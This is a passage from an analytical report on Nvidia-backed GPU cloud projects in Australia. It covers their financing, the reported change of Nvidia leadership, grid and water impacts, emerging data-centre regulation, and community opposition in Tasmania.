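| Nvidia's total over six years, including its profit on the sale | +605 | +20 | −770 |

The bank gets its money back in all three cases, which is why lenders like the arrangement. Without Nvidia's minimum, the neocloud would be almost US$60 million short every year if demand were weak, and would probably default.

The neocloud's owners have less protection than the bank. In the two bad cases, they would recover about US$80 million of their US$150 million.

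Outside customers would have to pay about US$2.45 per GPU-hour on average for the cluster to cover its costs and return its owners' money. If they are likely to pay at least that for six years, the project is sound, and Nvidia's promise mainly helps the project borrow. At a lower price, the cluster loses money, and Nvidia covers part of the loss from its profit on the GPUs. Below about US$1.50, Nvidia would have been better off not selling the GPUs.

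Nvidia can also support projects that a bank would reject, because a bank earns only interest and loses its own money if a loan fails, while Nvidia can give back most of a large profit before it is worse off. That profit could tempt Nvidia to support too many clusters, since a project can be bad for its owners and still break even for Nvidia.

The biggest uncertainty is the price in the fifth and sixth years, when the GPUs will compete with much newer ones. Sharon AI expects most outside customers for its Nvidia-backed GPUs to sign for three to five years, so some will need new customers before Nvidia's guarantee ends.

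### After Jensen Huang's resignation

In October, after Firmus withdrew its share sale, Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the company, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus*. If lenders wanted owners to provide 20% of the cost of the chips, for example, a US$500 million investment would support US$2.5 billion of purchases, less than a third of the Batam order.

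On November 12, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Nvidia made Kress interim chief executive. She remains chief financial officer while the board looks for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. The new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board expected Nvidia's "customer commitments" to continue without interruption.

His statement covers promises that Nvidia had already made, but not necessarily deals it was still negotiating. Huang had been the driving force behind Nvidia's investments in AI startups and small cloud companies. After the resignation, The Information ran the headline *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint*, linking the Firmus deal and one with the British neocloud Nscale to Nvidia's continued investment.

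When Nvidia reported its results on November 17, Kress said that Nvidia would look very closely at the soundness of each company and its business plan, but she didn't announce an end to the investments, as 박 reported. She also said that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

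Kress had defended the same arrangements in August, so a sudden reversal under her seems unlikely. A permanent chief executive might be more cautious. Firmus would suffer most from more caution because it still needs new money, while Sharon AI mainly needs Nvidia to honor an existing contract.

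## Electricity, water and local consent

Running 2 GW of data centers at full load for a year would take 17.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. That is about a tenth of the annual supply in the National Electricity Market (NEM), the grid and wholesale market that covers eastern and southern Australia, including Tasmania. Data centers don't run at full load all year, and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the NEM, expects much slower growth than Nvidia's target implies.

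### How much electricity is 2 gigawatts?

Grid-scale generators in the NEM supplied 178 TWh in 2024–25, according to PV Tech's *Australia's AEMO forecasts 229TWh of renewable energy generation by 2035*. The table compares that with 2 GW of data centers at different average loads.

| Average load | Electricity per year | Share of 2024–25 NEM supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 17.5 TWh | 9.8% |
| 75% | 13.1 TWh | 7.4% |
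| 27% | 4.7 TWh | 2.7% |

Data centers used an average of 27% of their grid connection capacity in the year to June 2026, according to AEMO's *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026). The share is low partly because a new site typically takes five to ten years to reach full load. A GPU cluster on a take-or-pay contract should fill up much faster, so 75% is a better guess for a finished AI factory. But if the 2 GW refers to grid connection capacity, actual demand could stay well below that for years.

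The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) counted about 165 data centers in the National Electricity Market (NEM). They used around 5 TWh in the year to June 2026, or 3% of the market's total consumption. Under Step Change, the scenario AEMO considers most likely, data centers will use about 15 TWh in the year to June 2030 (7.8%) and 34 TWh in the year to June 2036 (13%). In June, AEMO's long-term plan had projected the same 34 TWh for 2050, w.media reported. Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026), which presents the joint forecast behind these numbers, puts current data center demand outside the NEM at only 0.1 TWh.

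Nvidia's target exceeds AEMO's forecast that data centers will add about 10 TWh in the four years to June 2030. If Nvidia's partners met the target and ran at 75% load, they would add 13 TWh by the end of 2027. CDC and NEXTDC might have about 700 MW in service by then, which would use about 5 TWh and fit the forecast much more easily.

AEMO has reason to be cautious about developers' plans. It knows of 225 projects totaling 67 GW, roughly twice the NEM's record demand. Developers have canceled 36% of the projects that were in development for its 2025 forecast. iTnews' *AEMO predicts seven-fold rise in data centre power use over next decade* (2026) gives more than 40%, which includes projects that went backwards in the connection process.

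The annual total also doesn't show when the electricity is needed. At 75% load, 2 GW of data centers would draw 1.5 GW on a still winter evening, when solar panels produce nothing and households are cooking and heating. Supplying that load takes "firm" capacity, which is power available on demand from batteries, hydro or gas. In *Reliability can be maintained with timely investment as demand grows* (2026), AEMO wrote that further investment may be needed to keep supply reliable beyond 2030, but it didn't predict blackouts.

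### Getting a grid connection

A large data center goes through roughly five steps to connect to the NEM:

1. The developer sends an enquiry to the local network company with the site's location, size and timing.
2. It files an application that includes computer models of its electrical equipment.
3. The network company and AEMO simulate hot days, line failures and other faults with the new site connected. This shows which parts of the grid need upgrades.
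4. The network company makes an offer, and the two sides sign a connection agreement. IREN has reached this step at Bundey.
5. They build and test the equipment before the site draws power.

The developer pays for its own line and substation equipment, but not always for upgrades deeper in the shared network. A network company can often add the remaining cost to its regulated asset base, the pool of past investment that all its customers repay through their bills. If the developer then goes bankrupt, households may pay for equipment that nobody uses.

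In August 2026 the federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, to make data centers on local distribution networks also pay for upgrades they cause on the high-voltage transmission network (Bowen, 2026). A data center would probably have to provide a bank guarantee or cash, and network companies couldn't charge other customers for upgrades that a data center had abandoned. The law firm Mallesons summarized Bowen's requests in *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026).

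Sites connected directly to the transmission network would pay into state energy schemes, probably based on the capacity they reserve rather than the electricity they use. This could be expensive for the many sites that use only a quarter of their reserved capacity.

The AEMC normally takes 6 to 12 months to handle such a request. Bowen didn't say whether the changes would cover projects that have already applied. Mallesons expects a preference for broad coverage, so developers could face higher charges after committing to build.

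New South Wales accounts for 66% of data center demand in the National Electricity Market. *Hefty network fees discussed* (Hannam, 2026) reported that some data center proposals in the state are among the largest in the world. On August 5, the state government introduced a bill that would let its energy minister control grid access for data centers with connections of 5 MW or more, and charge them for the network they need.

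### Why a sudden disconnection is dangerous

Data centers protect their computers from voltage dips by switching to batteries within milliseconds, which removes their load from the grid. A lightning strike on a transmission line can lower the voltage across a whole region, so dozens of data centers may switch at the same moment.

Generators then produce more power than customers use, so frequency and voltage rise. If they rise far enough, protective equipment disconnects generators or lines, which creates a new disturbance. In the worst case, the failures spread until a whole region loses power.

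In the United States, 60 data centers drawing 1.5 GW disconnected together, according to Energy Magazine's *AEMC finalises NEM connection overhaul* (2025). The grid survived, but Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM) is far smaller than the main American grids. On a sunny spring day, demand on the NEM's large generators can fall to about 10 GW, so a disconnection of that size would remove about 15% of it. CDC and NEXTDC alone will have about 1.3 GW of data center capacity in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory once they finish their current projects.

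In March 2026 the Australian Energy Market Commission published a draft rule in *Improving the NEM access standards* (2026). The rule would require large data centers to stay connected during specified faults and return quickly to normal consumption. They would also have to detect and respond to instability, such as growing power swings.

The draft sorts sites into tiers so that the requirements fit each site's effect on the grid. On local distribution networks, the threshold for a large load would rise from 5 MW to 30 MW, according to the AEMC. The standards would largely match those in use or proposed in Texas, Ireland and Finland, which should make it easier to buy suitable equipment.

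Renew Economy noted that the rule wouldn't apply to data centers that are already connected, so those could still disconnect from the grid at the same time. After objections to the draft, the AEMC reopened the size tiers and ride-through requirements for discussion and moved its final decision to October 29, 2026. In July, AEMO asked for a further rule to give it more information about large loads and more control over how they operate.

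### What does "100% renewable" mean?

CDC's claim that its facilities use 100% renewable electricity could describe several quite different arrangements.

The simplest way for a data center to claim renewable power is to buy certificates. A wind or solar farm earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. A data center that buys enough certificates can call its supply renewable, although it draws the same mix of power as its neighbors. If the farm would have run anyway, the purchase gives the farm's owner some extra income but may not lead anyone to build another.

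A company can also sign a long-term contract with an existing plant, which gives it a predictable price but doesn't add any supply. Other customers have to replace the power they used to get from that plant, often with coal or gas. Firmus's contract with Hydro Tasmania, which mostly runs long-established dams, may be of this type unless it also pays for new capacity.

Companies have the strongest claim to using renewable power when they fund a new plant that wouldn't otherwise exist. To generate 13 TWh a year this way, Nvidia's partners would have to support around 4.3 GW of new wind farms or 6 GW of new solar farms, at typical Australian output. Such projects usually take several years, so most of this capacity couldn't be ready by the end of 2027.

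#### Annual and hourly matching

A company that funds new renewable plants may still depend on fossil fuels at night. For example, a data center that draws a constant 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. A new solar farm that averages 240 MW for ten hours a day generates the same amount, so the data center counts as 100% renewable on a daily or annual basis, even though the farm generates nothing for the other 14 hours.

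When supply and demand are compared hour by hour, the solar farm covers only the 1,000 MWh that the data center uses in daylight, or 42% of its demand. The other 1,400 MWh of solar power goes to the grid around midday, when Australia often has more than it can use. At night the data center draws 1,400 MWh from whichever plants are running. Matching the data center's demand every hour would require a very large battery or a mix of solar, wind and hydro.

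AEMC (2026) recommended an approach between annual and hourly matching. Data centers would buy certificates from new renewable plants under the existing federal Renewable Electricity Guarantee of Origin scheme. They would have separate obligations for different periods of the day, such as peak and off-peak, so they couldn't use certificates from midday solar to cover evening demand. They would also need contracts for enough firm capacity to cover their load.

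A data center without those contracts would face fines. It could also be among the first to lose power in a shortage, an idea Bowen took up in an October rule change proposal, according to *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* (Hannam, 2026). Nvidia's power-management software could help a site cut its load before it lost power.

The main weakness is that the AEMC would let data centers use certificates from existing plants at first, because new plants take so long to build and connect. *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later* (Williamson, 2026) reported that this approach could add A$40 billion to power bills. A transition period seems unavoidable for sites opening in 2027, but a data center could rely on existing plants for many years if the final rules don't set an end date.

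### Water or electricity?

Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that removed 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would use around 1.3 billion liters a year, enough to fill more than 500 Olympic swimming pools.

A site can avoid this water use with chillers and dry coolers, but chillers need electricity. A typical chiller uses 1 MW to remove 4 or 5 MW of heat, so cooling the same site with chillers all year would take 20 to 25 MW. Some of the water use would also move to power stations, because a coal plant with cooling towers evaporates one to two liters per kilowatt-hour it generates. Wind and solar farms use almost no water.

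Nvidia's warm-liquid design makes the choice easier, because it reduces the need for both chillers and evaporation.

Data centers described as having "zero water" or "closed-loop" cooling may still use water. The closed loop that serves the racks has to pass its heat to the outside air, and some sites use evaporation for that step. CDC makes a stronger claim, that its main cooling system consumes no water. That claim doesn't cover bathrooms, filling and topping up the pipes, or water used at power stations.

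Measured or licensed water use for individual Australian sites is hard to find, so outsiders can't easily check claims about it. Firmus's 84 MW site in Launceston would use a theoretical maximum of about 1.1 billion liters a year if evaporation removed all the heat. A design that relies on dry coolers would use a tiny fraction of that. A meter reading would show the actual amount, but Tasmanian residents are still asking for a public register of data centers' water and energy use.

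### Which rules are binding?

Most of the new rules for data centers weren't yet law in late 2026. Developers had to get planning approval and comply with existing electricity and environmental law, but governments were still writing the requirements specific to AI.

| Measure | What it would require | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal expectations | Contributions on energy, water and local benefits | Published March 2026; not binding |
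| National standards | New power supply, full payment of grid costs, efficient water use, suitable sites, training | Federal government plans to legislate in early 2027 |
| AEMC connection standards | Staying connected during grid faults | Draft March 2026; final decision scheduled for October 29 |
| Bowen's network cost changes | Payment for shared grid upgrades | Requested August 2026 |
| NSW policy framework | Six principles, including investment in extra water and energy supply | Guidelines since August 17, 2026; meeting them earns a faster assessment |
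| NSW grid access bill | Payment for network upgrades, under schemes the minister declares | Introduced August 5, 2026 |

Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres* reported in July that mandatory national standards would replace the voluntary expectations. On August 26, National Cabinet, which brings together the prime minister and the state and territory leaders, supported the plan. *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the federal proposal would require large data centers to add at least as much energy to the grid as they take from it.

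Under the agreement, Queensland and the Northern Territory won't have to require that the new power be renewable, Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* reported. The federal government had wanted that requirement but made a concession after both objected. A data center there might meet the standard with new gas generation. The concession matters less for Nvidia's program, because nearly all of its partners' known large sites are in other states.

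In September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set out the government's plans in more detail in a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026). It proposed that large data centers "impose no net costs on consumers and communities" and consult local people meaningfully. Hannam's *Massive loophole* (2026) reported doubts about how strictly the proposals would require developers to use renewable power and keep emissions low.

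According to Mansour and colleagues, the company that runs New South Wales's transmission network already makes several of the proposed obligations a condition of connecting. Developers that need a connection there have little choice but to comply, even though the obligations are not yet law.

As an incentive, New South Wales also commits to assess within 75 days any project that meets its guidelines, according to Infrastructure NSW's *NSW releases data centre policy framework and guidelines* (2026). The state has asked its pricing regulator to review what data centers pay for water.

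The federal Senate and the New South Wales upper house have each been holding an inquiry into the industry. The Senate's terms of reference cover existing regulation, government deals with AI companies, and effects on communities, water and energy, according to a submission from the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA 2026). In September, the Senate inquiry heard an allegation that New South Wales planning officials had skipped consultation with key agencies on a proposed data center and gas power station after the developer threatened to sue (The Point, *Developer's legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development*). If the allegation is true, a promise of faster approval could make an existing problem worse.

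### Launceston and the Tasmanian campaign

Firmus was already building its St Leonards data center in Launceston when opposition to AI data centers became a statewide issue. On September 2, 2026, Tasmania's lower house received a petition with 10,035 signatures, equal to almost 2% of the state's population. It called for a halt to every unfinished AI data center, which would have included St Leonards.

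The petitioners didn't object to AI itself. According to SmarterArticles (2026), in *Ten Thousand Tasmanians Said Wait*, they wanted the halt to last until Tasmania had:

- planning laws written for data centers
- a public register of their energy and water use
- parliamentary oversight of any site drawing more than 50 MW
- a guarantee of permanent local jobs
- protection for households against higher utility prices

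Concern about electricity is reasonable in a state as small as Tasmania, which uses roughly 10 to 11 TWh a year. At 75% load, St Leonards would use about 0.55 TWh, or 5% of that. Firmus's three proposed sites total more than 400 MW and would use at least 2.6 TWh, about a quarter of the state's current consumption. Tasmania has plenty of hydro power in wet years but imports electricity from the mainland in dry years, so a constant load of that size would make a drought harder to manage.

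St Leonards alone is much less of a problem for the grid. Its opponents' better argument is that Firmus started building before the state had rules for such sites or a way for the public to check how much they consume.

#### How Firmus has responded

Firmus has promoted its sites as energy-efficient. Its contract with Hydro Tasmania should give it a reliable supply of electricity but doesn't by itself protect households from higher prices.

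Firmus has also spent heavily on local sport. In September it announced sponsorships in cricket, basketball and Australian rules football, including a six-year football deal that funds community teams. Noble (2026) argued in *The great data centre sportswash begins* that Firmus was trying to buy public approval for its largest proposal, at Wesley Vale in the northwest. The money benefits the clubs but doesn't address any of the petition's five demands.

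At a hearing in November, Firmus faced questions about energy use, community benefits, electronic waste and hundreds of backup generators, according to LAFM's *Disel generator use generates confusion at data center hearing* (2026). Data centers normally run backup diesel generators only for tests and power failures, but hundreds running together can produce noticeable noise and fumes. Residents have good reason to ask how often that will happen.

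#### Approvals so far

The three sites are at different stages:

| Site | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| St Leonards, Launceston | Under construction |
| Bell Bay | George Town Council approved it on August 25, by six votes to one |
| Wesley Vale | Application lodged with Latrobe Council; request for "major project" status before the planning minister in early November |

The petition therefore hasn't stopped construction at St Leonards. LAFM's *Firmus facility greenlit by council* (2026) reported another council decision in Firmus's favor in early November.

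Wesley Vale is the main remaining dispute. The local council says it lacks the capacity to assess such a large project, according to Noble. In Tasmania, major project status moves the decision from the council to an independent panel, whose assessment is usually longer and more detailed. Firmus has tried to avoid this by describing a data center as "modest", according to Cedar News' *Firmus talks down 'modest' data centre* (2026). That description is hard to defend if the site needs more power than the council feels able to assess.

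Opposition was still growing in November. LAFM's *Shefield townhall turnout in the triple digits over data centers* (2026) described a packed public meeting in Sheffield, a small town in the same part of the state. The opposition may also affect Firmus's ability to raise money. The Queenslander reported that when the company's share sale failed in October, Rob Talevski, chief executive of the broker WeBull Australia, said the backlash suggested that data centers might be harder to build than investors had thought.

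### The industry's case

Supporters argue that data centers bring investment, jobs and new power plants. New South Wales has 19 data center projects worth A$50.3 billion in its planning system for major developments, according to techpartner.news' *NSW government unveils data centre policy framework*. But much of the cost of an AI factory goes to imported GPUs, and that money leaves the country almost immediately. Local builders, electricians and engineers get a larger share of what companies spend on the buildings and grid connections.

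Permanent jobs are a weak argument for the data centers. If they employed as many people per gigawatt as IREN expects at its Bundey campus, 2 GW of data centers would support only about 500 permanent jobs. Bundey would need around US$100 million of computing equipment for each permanent job.

This count leaves out jobs at companies that use the computers. Cheaper or more reliable computing could help companies such as Heidi and Atlassian grow, and the jobs they add might eventually outnumber the ones on site. But those jobs could be anywhere, so a town that hosts a data center may not get any of them.

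The argument about new electricity generation is stronger. Deloitte describes data centers as potential "anchor tenants" for clean energy. A developer can borrow more easily for a wind farm if a large, creditworthy company has agreed to buy its output for many years. CDC's and NEXTDC's biggest customers could sign such agreements, and a company spending billions of dollars on GPUs can afford power plants.

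The case depends on data centers signing contracts for power plants that are not yet built, about as fast as they add demand. Support for requiring this extends beyond the industry's opponents. In February 2026 an alliance of industry groups, unions and environmental organizations proposed that data centers invest in their own renewable energy and train workers, according to the Clean Energy Council's *Data centre rush must power itself says industry, unions and environment groups* (2026). The Australian Greens' *PM's data centre backflip is a climate and energy disaster* (2026) went further and called for a moratorium until the national standards are ready.

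Data centers could also lower other customers' bills. Much of the cost of a power network is fixed, so a new customer that uses spare capacity helps pay for existing lines. This works best when the site is near a strong part of the grid and can reduce its load on the few days when the network is full. Other customers lose this benefit if they have to pay for expensive upgrades to serve the new site, so Bowen's proposed rules on network costs may matter more to households than the number of data centers.
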